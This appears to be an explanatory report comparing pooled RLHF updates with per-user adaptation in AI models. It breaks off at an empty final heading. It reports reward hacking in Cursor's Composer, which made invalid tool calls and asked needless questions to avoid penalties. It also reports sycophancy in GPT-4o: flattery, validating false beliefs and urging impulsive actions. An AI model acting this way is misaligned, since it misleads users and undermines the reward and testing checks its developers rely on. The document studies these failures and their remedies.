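# Adapting an AI model to each user versus updating one shared model from everyone's feedback

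## Where learning from users is stored: one shared model or something for each user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can learn from its users in two ways. In a *pooled update*, the developer uses feedback from many users to change the weights of the single model that serves all of them. A *per-user adaptation* is something the developer stores for one person, such as a memory of how they like their answers, a profile or a small set of personal weights, and it changes only that person's answers. The difference matters most when the learning goes wrong, because a mistake learned by the shared model affects everyone who uses it, while one in a per-user adaptation affects only that user.

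Both methods start from a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its *weights* and its *context window*. The weights are the many numbers set during training, which persist from one conversation to the next and serve every user. The context window is the text the model works from while writing an answer: the question, the conversation so far, and any instructions or notes that the developer's software adds. The software fills the context window afresh for each conversation, so its contents can differ from user to user. Together, the weights and context determine the model's *policy*, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over possible answers. Learning from users means shifting that distribution towards answers they like, which a developer can do by changing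 the weights or the contents of the context window.

### From human judgements to a changed model

The standard way to change a model's weights in response to human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, usually by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

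This last step tries to raise a number called the *reward signal*, which can combine several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and notes that their relative weighting shapes the trained model's behaviour. Any such score only approximates what people want. Training that raises it too aggressively will favour answers that score well but serve people badly, so developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy.

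The judgements can come from paid annotators or from a deployed assistant's own users, who supply them in two forms. *Explicit feedback* is a rating the user deliberately gives, such as a thumbs-up. *Implicit feedback* is a signal the developer infers from behaviour, such as copying the answer, keeping an edit, or replying in annoyance. The makers of the coding tool Cursor rely heavily on implicit feedback to train their model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that one round of this training made users 2.28% more likely to keep the model's edits and 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

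Neither form accurately shows what users think. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the problem as Y = Y* × T, where Y records whether the user copied the answer, Y* whether the user liked it, and T whether the user was inclined to act at all. People copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a pleasant chat, however much they enjoyed it. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore score good conversations too low.

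Explicit ratings have a related weakness, because few people give them. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users mostly respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The paper cites one deployed system whose satisfaction rate was 34% in raw feedback and 83% after correction. Ratings can also skew positive. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, thumbs-up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, though according to the study the people who rate are a self-selected group. Typed messages contain a different mix of feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5% were renewed attempts with a correction or clarification, while 1.25%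 expressed praise or satisfaction.

### One thumbs-up, two routes

Suppose a user, Ana, pastes in a cover letter and asks what the assistant thinks of it. She gets a short, warm reply and clicks thumbs-up.

On the pooled route, the click first sends her conversation to the developer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The company removes the link to her user ID, does not combine the rating with her other chats, and may train models on it. OpenAI also receives the whole conversation with a rating, even when the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

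The developer then turns Ana's click and many others into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases a new version to everyone. This can take months or hours. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that starts from billions of tokens (fragments of words) of user interaction. Ana may notice no difference, because her click was one of very many. Any effect it had applies to strangers' cover letters as much as hers. The new weights also contain no entry for her rating that she could open and delete.

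In the per-user approach, the click goes into Ana's own record. Pulse, a daily briefing in ChatGPT that OpenAI has decided to retire, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a card was one of the signals used to choose that user's later topics, and users could view and delete their feedback history. This feedback did not change anyone else's briefing.

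*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate memory of each user's preferences. Before acting, the agent looks up relevant notes in that user's memory and asks a question if it finds none. If the user objects to what it does, a language model judges whether the objection contains a lasting preference, and if so, the software rewrites the notes, but a "thank you" leaves them unchanged. In the paper's example, a user named Kate says she likes Coke. The agent later brings her Coke when she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea then, and the memory now holds both preferences. When her taste changes to coffee, she has to correct the agent again.

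Kate's corrections are easy to record because she gives them in words. Ana's thumbs-up doesn't show whether she liked the answer's warmth, brevity or advice. With a shared model trained on everyone's feedback, other people's ratings of other answers can help separate these possibilities. A system that learns only from Ana's clicks has to guess or wait for more of them.

ChatGPT both adapts to each user and uses people's chats to update a shared model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how the assistant draws on past chats, saved memories and other sources to shape one person's answers. It also says OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists model improvement under Data controls and memory under Personalization, so a user can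 have either one on without the other. Deleting a memory stops it from shaping that user's later answers, but does not reverse training that has already happened.

### The two objectives

The designs also differ in what they try to maximise. Let R_u stand for the average reward that user u would give to the model's answers, and let θ stand for the shared weights. A pooled update looks for

**the one θ that maximises Σ_u w_u · R_u(θ)**

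The sum runs over all users, and w_u is the weight that user u's preferences carry. Developers seldom set w_u by hand, since it follows from the way they add up the ratings. If the reward signal is a plain average of all thumbs, a user who gave n_u of the N ratings has weight n_u / N. Someone with thirty ratings counts thirty times as much as someone with one, and a user who never rates counts for nothing. (The formula is exact if everyone rates the same mixture of prompts and answers, and approximate otherwise.)

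Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove a matching result for comparisons between two answers. Ordinary RLHF estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as the share of recorded comparisons that A won. They call this majority voting, but each rating counts as a vote, so a *heavy rater*, a user who supplies far more feedback than most, has many votes. The minority would lose even if each person had one vote. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, and training on the average produces direct answers for all of them.

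Per-user adaptation replaces the single sum with a separate problem for each person. With θ fixed, it looks for

**for each user u, the a_u that maximises R_u(θ, a_u)**

where a_u is that user's memory, profile or personal weights. No w_u appears, because nobody else's reward is in the formula. The number of ratings still matters, but only for how well the developer knows this user's taste. Liang and colleagues use an objective of this kind when they count the occasions on which the agent's action differs from the best one for that user's current preferences, and try to keep the count low.

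One person's comparisons may be too few to fit an accurate model of that person (*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, 2024), so researchers often have users share part of the model. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, writes each user's reward as λ_u · φ(x, y). The function φ turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of features that is the same for everybody, and λ_u is how much user u cares about each feature. If the features were warmth and length, an answer would get the same scores for Ana and a brusque engineer, but they would weight those scores differently. It is unsettled whether such methods beat a single shared model. Kang cites some studies in which personalised methods do better and others in which models without personalisation do as well or better.

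### Where the learning sits and what the model receives about the user

A shared model can give users different answers if it is given different information about each of them. Jin and colleagues trained one set of weights on conversations from many users and gave the model a short written summary of each user's past conversations, which they call a persona. The shared model stores the lesson that a certain kind of person likes a certain kind of answer, and applies it to anyone whose summary looks similar.

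The reverse arrangement also exists. A developer can train a single user's own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model (the common kind is called LoRA). The adapter changes the answers that user gets even if the context window contains nothing about them beyond the current conversation. Where feedback is stored can therefore vary independently of what information the model receives about a user.

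| Arrangement | What feedback changes | What the model receives about the user | Whose answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Shared weights | The current conversation | Everyone's |
| Shared model with personas, as in Jin and colleagues | Shared weights | A summary of past conversations | Everyone's, in ways that depend on the summary |
| Memory, as in Liang and colleagues | One user's notes | The relevant notes | That user's |
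| Personal adapter | One user's extra weights | The current conversation | That user's |

Some systems combine a shared model with something stored for each user. Li and colleagues, for example, train the shared model together with a learned vector for each user, which can consist of a common part plus a personal offset. A new user gets only the common part until the system has some of their feedback.

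### Two suspicions

Both designs raise a worry because people often enjoy being agreed with. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising someone when the facts, or that person's own interests, call for correction. If Ana's cover letter was weak, the warm reply was sycophantic, and her thumbs-up rewarded it. An *echo chamber* is a loop in which a system repeats a person's or group's views back to them and so strengthens those views.

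Per-user adaptation may concentrate these harms on individuals. Ana's record contains only her own approval. If the assistant learns from it that she likes praise, it praises her more, and her approval of that praise reinforces the lesson. The same could happen with her politics or her theory about her health, and the developer might not notice, because averages across all users would hardly change. Gârbacea, who argues for personalised models, accepts that they carry risks of filter bubbles and manipulation.

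Pooling feedback may have the opposite problem of spreading a few people's quirks to everyone. The users who rate responses are an unusual minority, yet what they reward becomes the default for users who never rated anything. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o using thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update and judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised more personalisation as part of the remedy. Days later it added that the model's memory of a user had in some cases made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

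## How pooled ratings change one model and can teach it to flatter everyone

The GPT-4o update was one round of a repeating process in which a developer releases a new version of the shared model and then starts the next round of training from users' reactions to it.

### The loop at Cursor

Cursor's engineers can run this loop several times a day. They tried it first on Tab, a model that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's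 engineers set that threshold when they chose the reward values, and users' behaviour supplied the information about p. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The method gives the right direction for changing the weights only if the reactions come from the version that engineers are training. Once they change the weights, the reactions they already have come from an older model. To get fresh data, which they call *on-policy*, they have to put each new version in front of users. For Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, deploying a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

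Composer does longer jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code at a user's request. Jackson and colleagues break its five-hour cycle into these steps:

1. Software in the editor records what users do and translates it into signals.
2. Data pipelines condense the signals from the current version into rewards.
3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights and applies it.
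4. The new version goes through test suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench, which look for significant losses of ability.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The third step needs large batches of data because each reaction carries little information. A programmer may delete a good edit after changing their mind, or send an annoyed message because the request was unclear. If half of all edits survive in users' code, the 2.28% improvement that Cursor measured would raise that share to about 51.1%. If engineers compared 10,000 edits from each version, chance would produce differences of around 0.7 percentage points, so the improvement would hardly stand out. With 100,000 edits from each, chance differences would shrink to about 0.2 points and the improvement would be clear. Few programmers produce that many edits alone, so detecting the improvement usually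 requires pooled data.

Cursor's figures come from an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users who keep the old one. Besides the gains in kept edits and the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups, the new version responded 10.3% faster.

The loop also taught Composer two bad habits, both caused by the rules for converting behaviour into reward. Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, which are commands to other software, such as an instruction to open a file. The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so it earned no reward, while a failed task earned a negative one. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, it therefore scored better by making an invalid call than by trying to complete the task. Training made invalid calls more common on such tasks until the engineers began counting them as failures.

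Composer's other habit was asking needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it could avoid a risky edit by asking the user to clarify. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

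When a long session gets a single score, one bad tool call among hundreds also barely affects the final reward, so training hardly discourages it. Cursor addressed this in a later model. According to its *Composer 2.5*, the engineers insert a short written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools exist. They then move the model's probabilities for that turn towards those it would have had with the hint. This correction depends on the developer's knowledge of what went wrong, not on whether the user was pleased.

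Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such faults easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring just gets a high score. Real users are trying to get work done and will complain, so each exploit leads to a bug report. This argument holds for faults that users dislike, such as broken tool calls, but many users like flattery and may not complain about it.

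### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated its model less often, releasing five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, staff test many changes to training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests of ability and chat quality, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test on a small number of users.

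The April candidate combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them was the new thumbs reward, which OpenAI still described as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen whenever training raises a weighted sum of several scores, because an answer can lose points on the old scores and still have a higher total if it gains enough on the new one.

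Before launch, the automated tests found no problem, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process. It chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' concerns and launched the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it partly measured the same approval that training had just raised. A more flattering model would probably do well on it. Cursor's A/B tests also measure what the reward measures, but keeping an edit in a working codebase is better evidence of quality than liking a reply.

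OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and users soon noticed the change. Besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Free users had the older model back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

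The prompt repair changed the text in every context window, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm, while the rollback replaced the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, suggested that prompting alone would not easily undo the problem because fine-tuning had embedded the behaviour in the weights. OpenAI's choice to restore the old weights as well as changing the prompt is consistent with that view.

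It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the change. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, in a longer explanation, it attributed the change to several updates, but called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each contributed. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy before deployment.

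### What one approval signal does alone

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a more controlled experiment on a similar change. They used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the same chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

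| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, and the helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert judgements. The result resembles the dilution that OpenAI described, since helpfulness fell as the new signal grew, even though the weights on helpfulness and safety never changed. The largest gain was from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13.

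The new versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also began to say goodbye too early and unprompted, because it was trained on hearts that people tend to leave at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn.

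Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and that it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal. A developer who relied on it alone would be training for warmth with little regard for truth. However, the study did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful answer can still be honest.

### How strongly ratings favour agreement

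These cases show that training a model for approval can make it less accurate, but not how much of this effect comes from a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta addressed this question in late 2026 in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They note that agreement is often correct, so counting how often a model agrees would overstate its sycophancy.

Their measure is *inappropriate agreement*, the share of answers that fail to challenge a claim when they should. An automated grader labels each claim by how well evidence supports it, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for personal experiences that nobody can check. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and combines the two. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, and did about as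 well on 99 more that experts had judged.

The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human choices between answers. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who chose as if the request were their own. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users of an open website where people compare models. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether people preferred the more agreeable one.

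| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred agreeable answers, but only modestly, and much of the preference was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, preferred answers agreed more often than rejected ones, by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were also less likely to dispute correct claims, by 2.5 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Chatbot Arena. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of being wrongly contradicted. When the researchers counted only agreement with claims that deserved a challenge, the gaps shrank to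 about two points or less.

Some results differ sharply from the averages. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters preferred the less agreeable answer. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Two other graders also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets.

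The differences between datasets suggest that the strength of the push depends on who rates and what the developer asks them to judge. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to thumbs clicks in a deployed assistant, because its voters are users judging answers in an open setting. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a conjecture about why it might matter that users do the rating. Raters may favour an answer that matches their own belief. If the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs clicks, a user with a misconception will tend to reward an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not have the same misconception. Neither team has tested the conjecture directly.

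Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined existing choices but did not train a model on them. Whether a gap of this size matters depends on how it affects a model trained on those choices.

### How training enlarges a small preference

In the Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won 28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8), or about 59% of the time.

Reward models usually turn such results into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of A beating B depends on the difference between their rewards, r:

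**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

A 59% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(28.4 / 19.8), or about 0.36. If training on this reward, with the usual penalty for drift, works perfectly, the result has a simple form:

**new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × r)**

Here β is the strength of optimisation, which is high when the penalty for drift is weak. Training therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.36β). A model that starts at 50/50 and trains with β = 5 ends with odds of about 6 to 1, so it gives the agreeable answer about 86% of the time, although raters preferred agreement in 59% of the relevant cases.

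The outcome depends on the strength of optimisation and on the starting point:

| Strength β | Starts at 50% agreeable | Starts at 10% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 19% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 86% | 40% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 27% |

This calculation is an illustration and does not predict the behaviour of any real system. It assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that agreement is the only difference between them that raters care about, that the reward difference is the same for every prompt, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that no other reward signal discourages agreement. The value β = 5 is arbitrary. The 86% is also not a rate of sycophancy, because much of the agreement in the Arena data was appropriate. Raters' preference for inappropriate agreement was weaker. In pairs where only one answer had this fault, that answer won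 10.9 / (10.9 + 8.8), or 55%, of the time. With β = 5 and a 50/50 start, the same calculation raises the share of such answers to about 74%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, agreement with users' false beliefs rises on a prompt exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this condition reduces to comparing average rewards. The size of the change also depends on how undecided the model was initially. If it almost never agreed with a falsehood, training has little to amplify, as the last column of the table suggests.

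Their analysis explains how one set of weights can come to flatter people who disagree with each other. Raters on both sides of an issue can prefer responses that agree with the stance in the prompt, so even a politically balanced dataset can teach a reward model that agreement is good. A shared model trained on that reward would tend to agree with users on either side.

Average reward can also be a poor guide to whether training will make a model more sycophantic. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. The reward may favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, if they overwhelmingly reject a few agreeing answers. A developer who checks only how often raters prefer agreement could wrongly predict whether sycophancy will rise or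 fall.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt they produced 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the rest, which were the majority. In a separate comparison on the full set of prompts, a version of the model that had been through full RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

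Even gentle optimisation can overshoot if the model already leans one way. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a 2024 paper, shows that the standard method multiplies the starting model's probabilities by those of the reward model. Suppose a model starts with 70% agreeable answers and raters prefer such answers 59% of the time. With β = 1, it ends at about 77%, which is more agreeable than either. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the starting model gives one answer all of the probability, so the raters' preferences have no effect and the minority answer disappears.

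Developers can limit the effect by optimising less hard, and Meta's work on chat characters shows one way to tell when optimisation has gone too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences because users' reactions were noisy. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model overused emoji.

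Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The team's goal was engagement, so this rule does not specifically guard against sycophancy. It caught the twelfth version partly because users engaged less with it, and a version that flattered people and kept them talking might not have triggered it. Over the whole project, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which the researchers regarded as an improvement.

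### Replacing the raters with an automated judge

If human preferences carry the bias, a developer could remove them from the reward. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models. Many training systems already use a language model as a judge to score answers against written criteria, called a *rubric*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such a judge can introduce the same problem.

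The researchers began with a catalogue of values that had appeared in 308,210 real conversations with AI, and chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value. Several of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for supportiveness favoured answers that validated the user's views, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also prepared a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

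They used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, the judge gave each a mark from 1 to 5, and training made the answers with above-average marks more probable. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the rubrics that emphasised a value showed inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of answers on average. For those trained on the opposite rubrics, the figure was 36.93%. The difference of 2.95 percentage points was positive for all 20 values, and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew throughout training:

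| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 |
| 250 | +1.07 |
| 500 | +1.66 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 |

The pattern fits the theory that more optimisation means more amplification, and the gap showed no sign of levelling off. But the effect is modest, because a model trained with a neutral rubric already agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of answers, and emphasising these values added only about two points. The same researchers found a larger effect when they gave models a profile of the user, which is a form of per-user adaptation.

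The researchers had picked values that would produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, the difference was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as intellectual objectivity. An automated judge can push a model towards or away from sycophancy, depending on what its rubric rewards. The experiment trained only one small model, so it shows how the fault can arise but not how common it is in commercial systems. Replacing human ratings with an automated judge does not prevent sycophancy if the judge's written criteria contain the same preference.

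### Penalising agreement directly

A more targeted remedy is to subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the existing reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a fixed amount, λ, whenever a prompt contains a false belief and the answer endorses it. In the Chatbot Arena illustration, if every agreeable answer endorsed something false, λ would be 0.36, which cancels the reward difference and leaves the model at 50/50. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the model had before this stage of training.

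The researchers proved that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic. To use the correction, a developer needs an automatic way to recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it. This is difficult because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections.

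Existing graders disagree too often to make this easy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same 28,402 answers, each pair gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for only 71–78% of them. The strictest grader flagged 42.1% of answers and the most lenient 30.6%. If a developer built one of these graders into the reward, training would favour answers that the grader wrongly let through, much as Cursor's training favoured broken tool calls while its engineers were discarding them.

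## How a few heavy raters can steer the shared model

When a developer simply adds ratings up, a small group that rates constantly can outweigh everybody else.

Suppose 1,000 users choose between answers in two styles, A and B. Ten of them give 500 ratings each and the other 990 give five each. The ten supply 5,000 of the 9,950 ratings, so 1% of the raters provide half of the data. They choose style A 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 40% of the time. Pooled support for A is then

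**(5,000 × 0.9 + 4,950 × 0.4) / 9,950 = 65%**

The average user chooses A only 40.5% of the time, because the ten heavy raters are 1% of the population. The developer would conclude that users prefer A when on average they prefer B. Training can then widen the error. Under the simplified formula used earlier for agreeable answers, a model that starts at 50/50 and trains with β = 5 on the pooled ratings would use style A about 96% of the time, compared with about 13% if it trained on the average user's preference.

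The *effective number of raters* measures how concentrated the ratings are. If n is the number of ratings each user gives, it equals (Σn)² / Σn², which here is 9,950² / (10 × 500² + 990 × 5²), or about 39. If each person's ratings express one stable taste, the pooled average is about as reliable as an average over 39 people who rate equally often. The result depends heavily on who the ten heavy raters are. If they chose A only 10% of the time, A's pooled support would fall from 65% to 25%, with no change in the other 990 users' ratings.

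A developer can reduce this dependence by changing how much each user counts:

| Rule | Weight of the ten heavy raters | Support for A | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 50% | 65% | 39 |
| At most 20 ratings per user | 4% | 42% | 922 |
| Each user weighted by the square root of their ratings | 9% | 45% | 597 |
| Every user counts equally | 1% | 40.5% | 1,000 |

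The cap discards 4,800 ratings, almost half the data, but the resulting estimate depends on far more people. In this example, any cap of 123 or lower would have kept A's support under 50%.

### How unevenly people rate

No developer of a commercial assistant appears to have published how many ratings each user gives. The evidence comes mostly from public websites where people vote, and it varies by site.

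Ebert (2025), in *3D Arena*, gives the clearest figures on how votes are spread across users. The paper describes a website where visitors compare 3D objects that AI models have generated from images. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 per user and a mean of 15.2. About 61.6% of users cast one to ten votes, 34.7% cast 11 to 50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert reads this as broad participation without a dominant group of "super voters". But votes could still be quite concentrated, because the roughly 300 users who cast more than 50 must account for at least 12% of the total and possibly as much as 65%.

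Ratings are more lopsided on Community Notes, where volunteers on X attach explanatory notes to posts and rate each other's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) counts 227,702 people who wrote about 1.6 million notes over four years. A small group wrote a large share of the notes, and a small group supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings.

The data that researchers use to train and test chatbots can come from very few people. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compare their site with two other collections. Chatbot Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had about 66,500 conversations from 13,500 users, or 4.9 each. HH-RLHF, the crowdworker collection in which people most clearly preferred agreeable answers, had about 339,000 conversations from 143 people, or nearly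 2,400 each. These averages don't show how unevenly people rated within each collection, but HH-RLHF's effective number of raters would be only 143 even if everyone had contributed equally.

Most users of an assistant never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and those ratings came from around 120 conversations. Even if each of those conversations had a different user, two-thirds of the users rated nothing.

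Some users also give more implicit feedback than others. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and found that feedback, most of it negative, was common in later turns. A developer who learned from these messages would probably get more feedback from people who hold long conversations. Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often end the conversation.

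The people who rate also differ from the general public. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a survey of 270 contributors, who mostly identified as male but varied widely in education and knowledge of AI. The project recruited respondents through its Discord channel, which probably favoured active contributors. If so, the survey is a poor guide to contributors as a whole, but it may describe those with the most weight in the data rather well.

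### When the influence spreads

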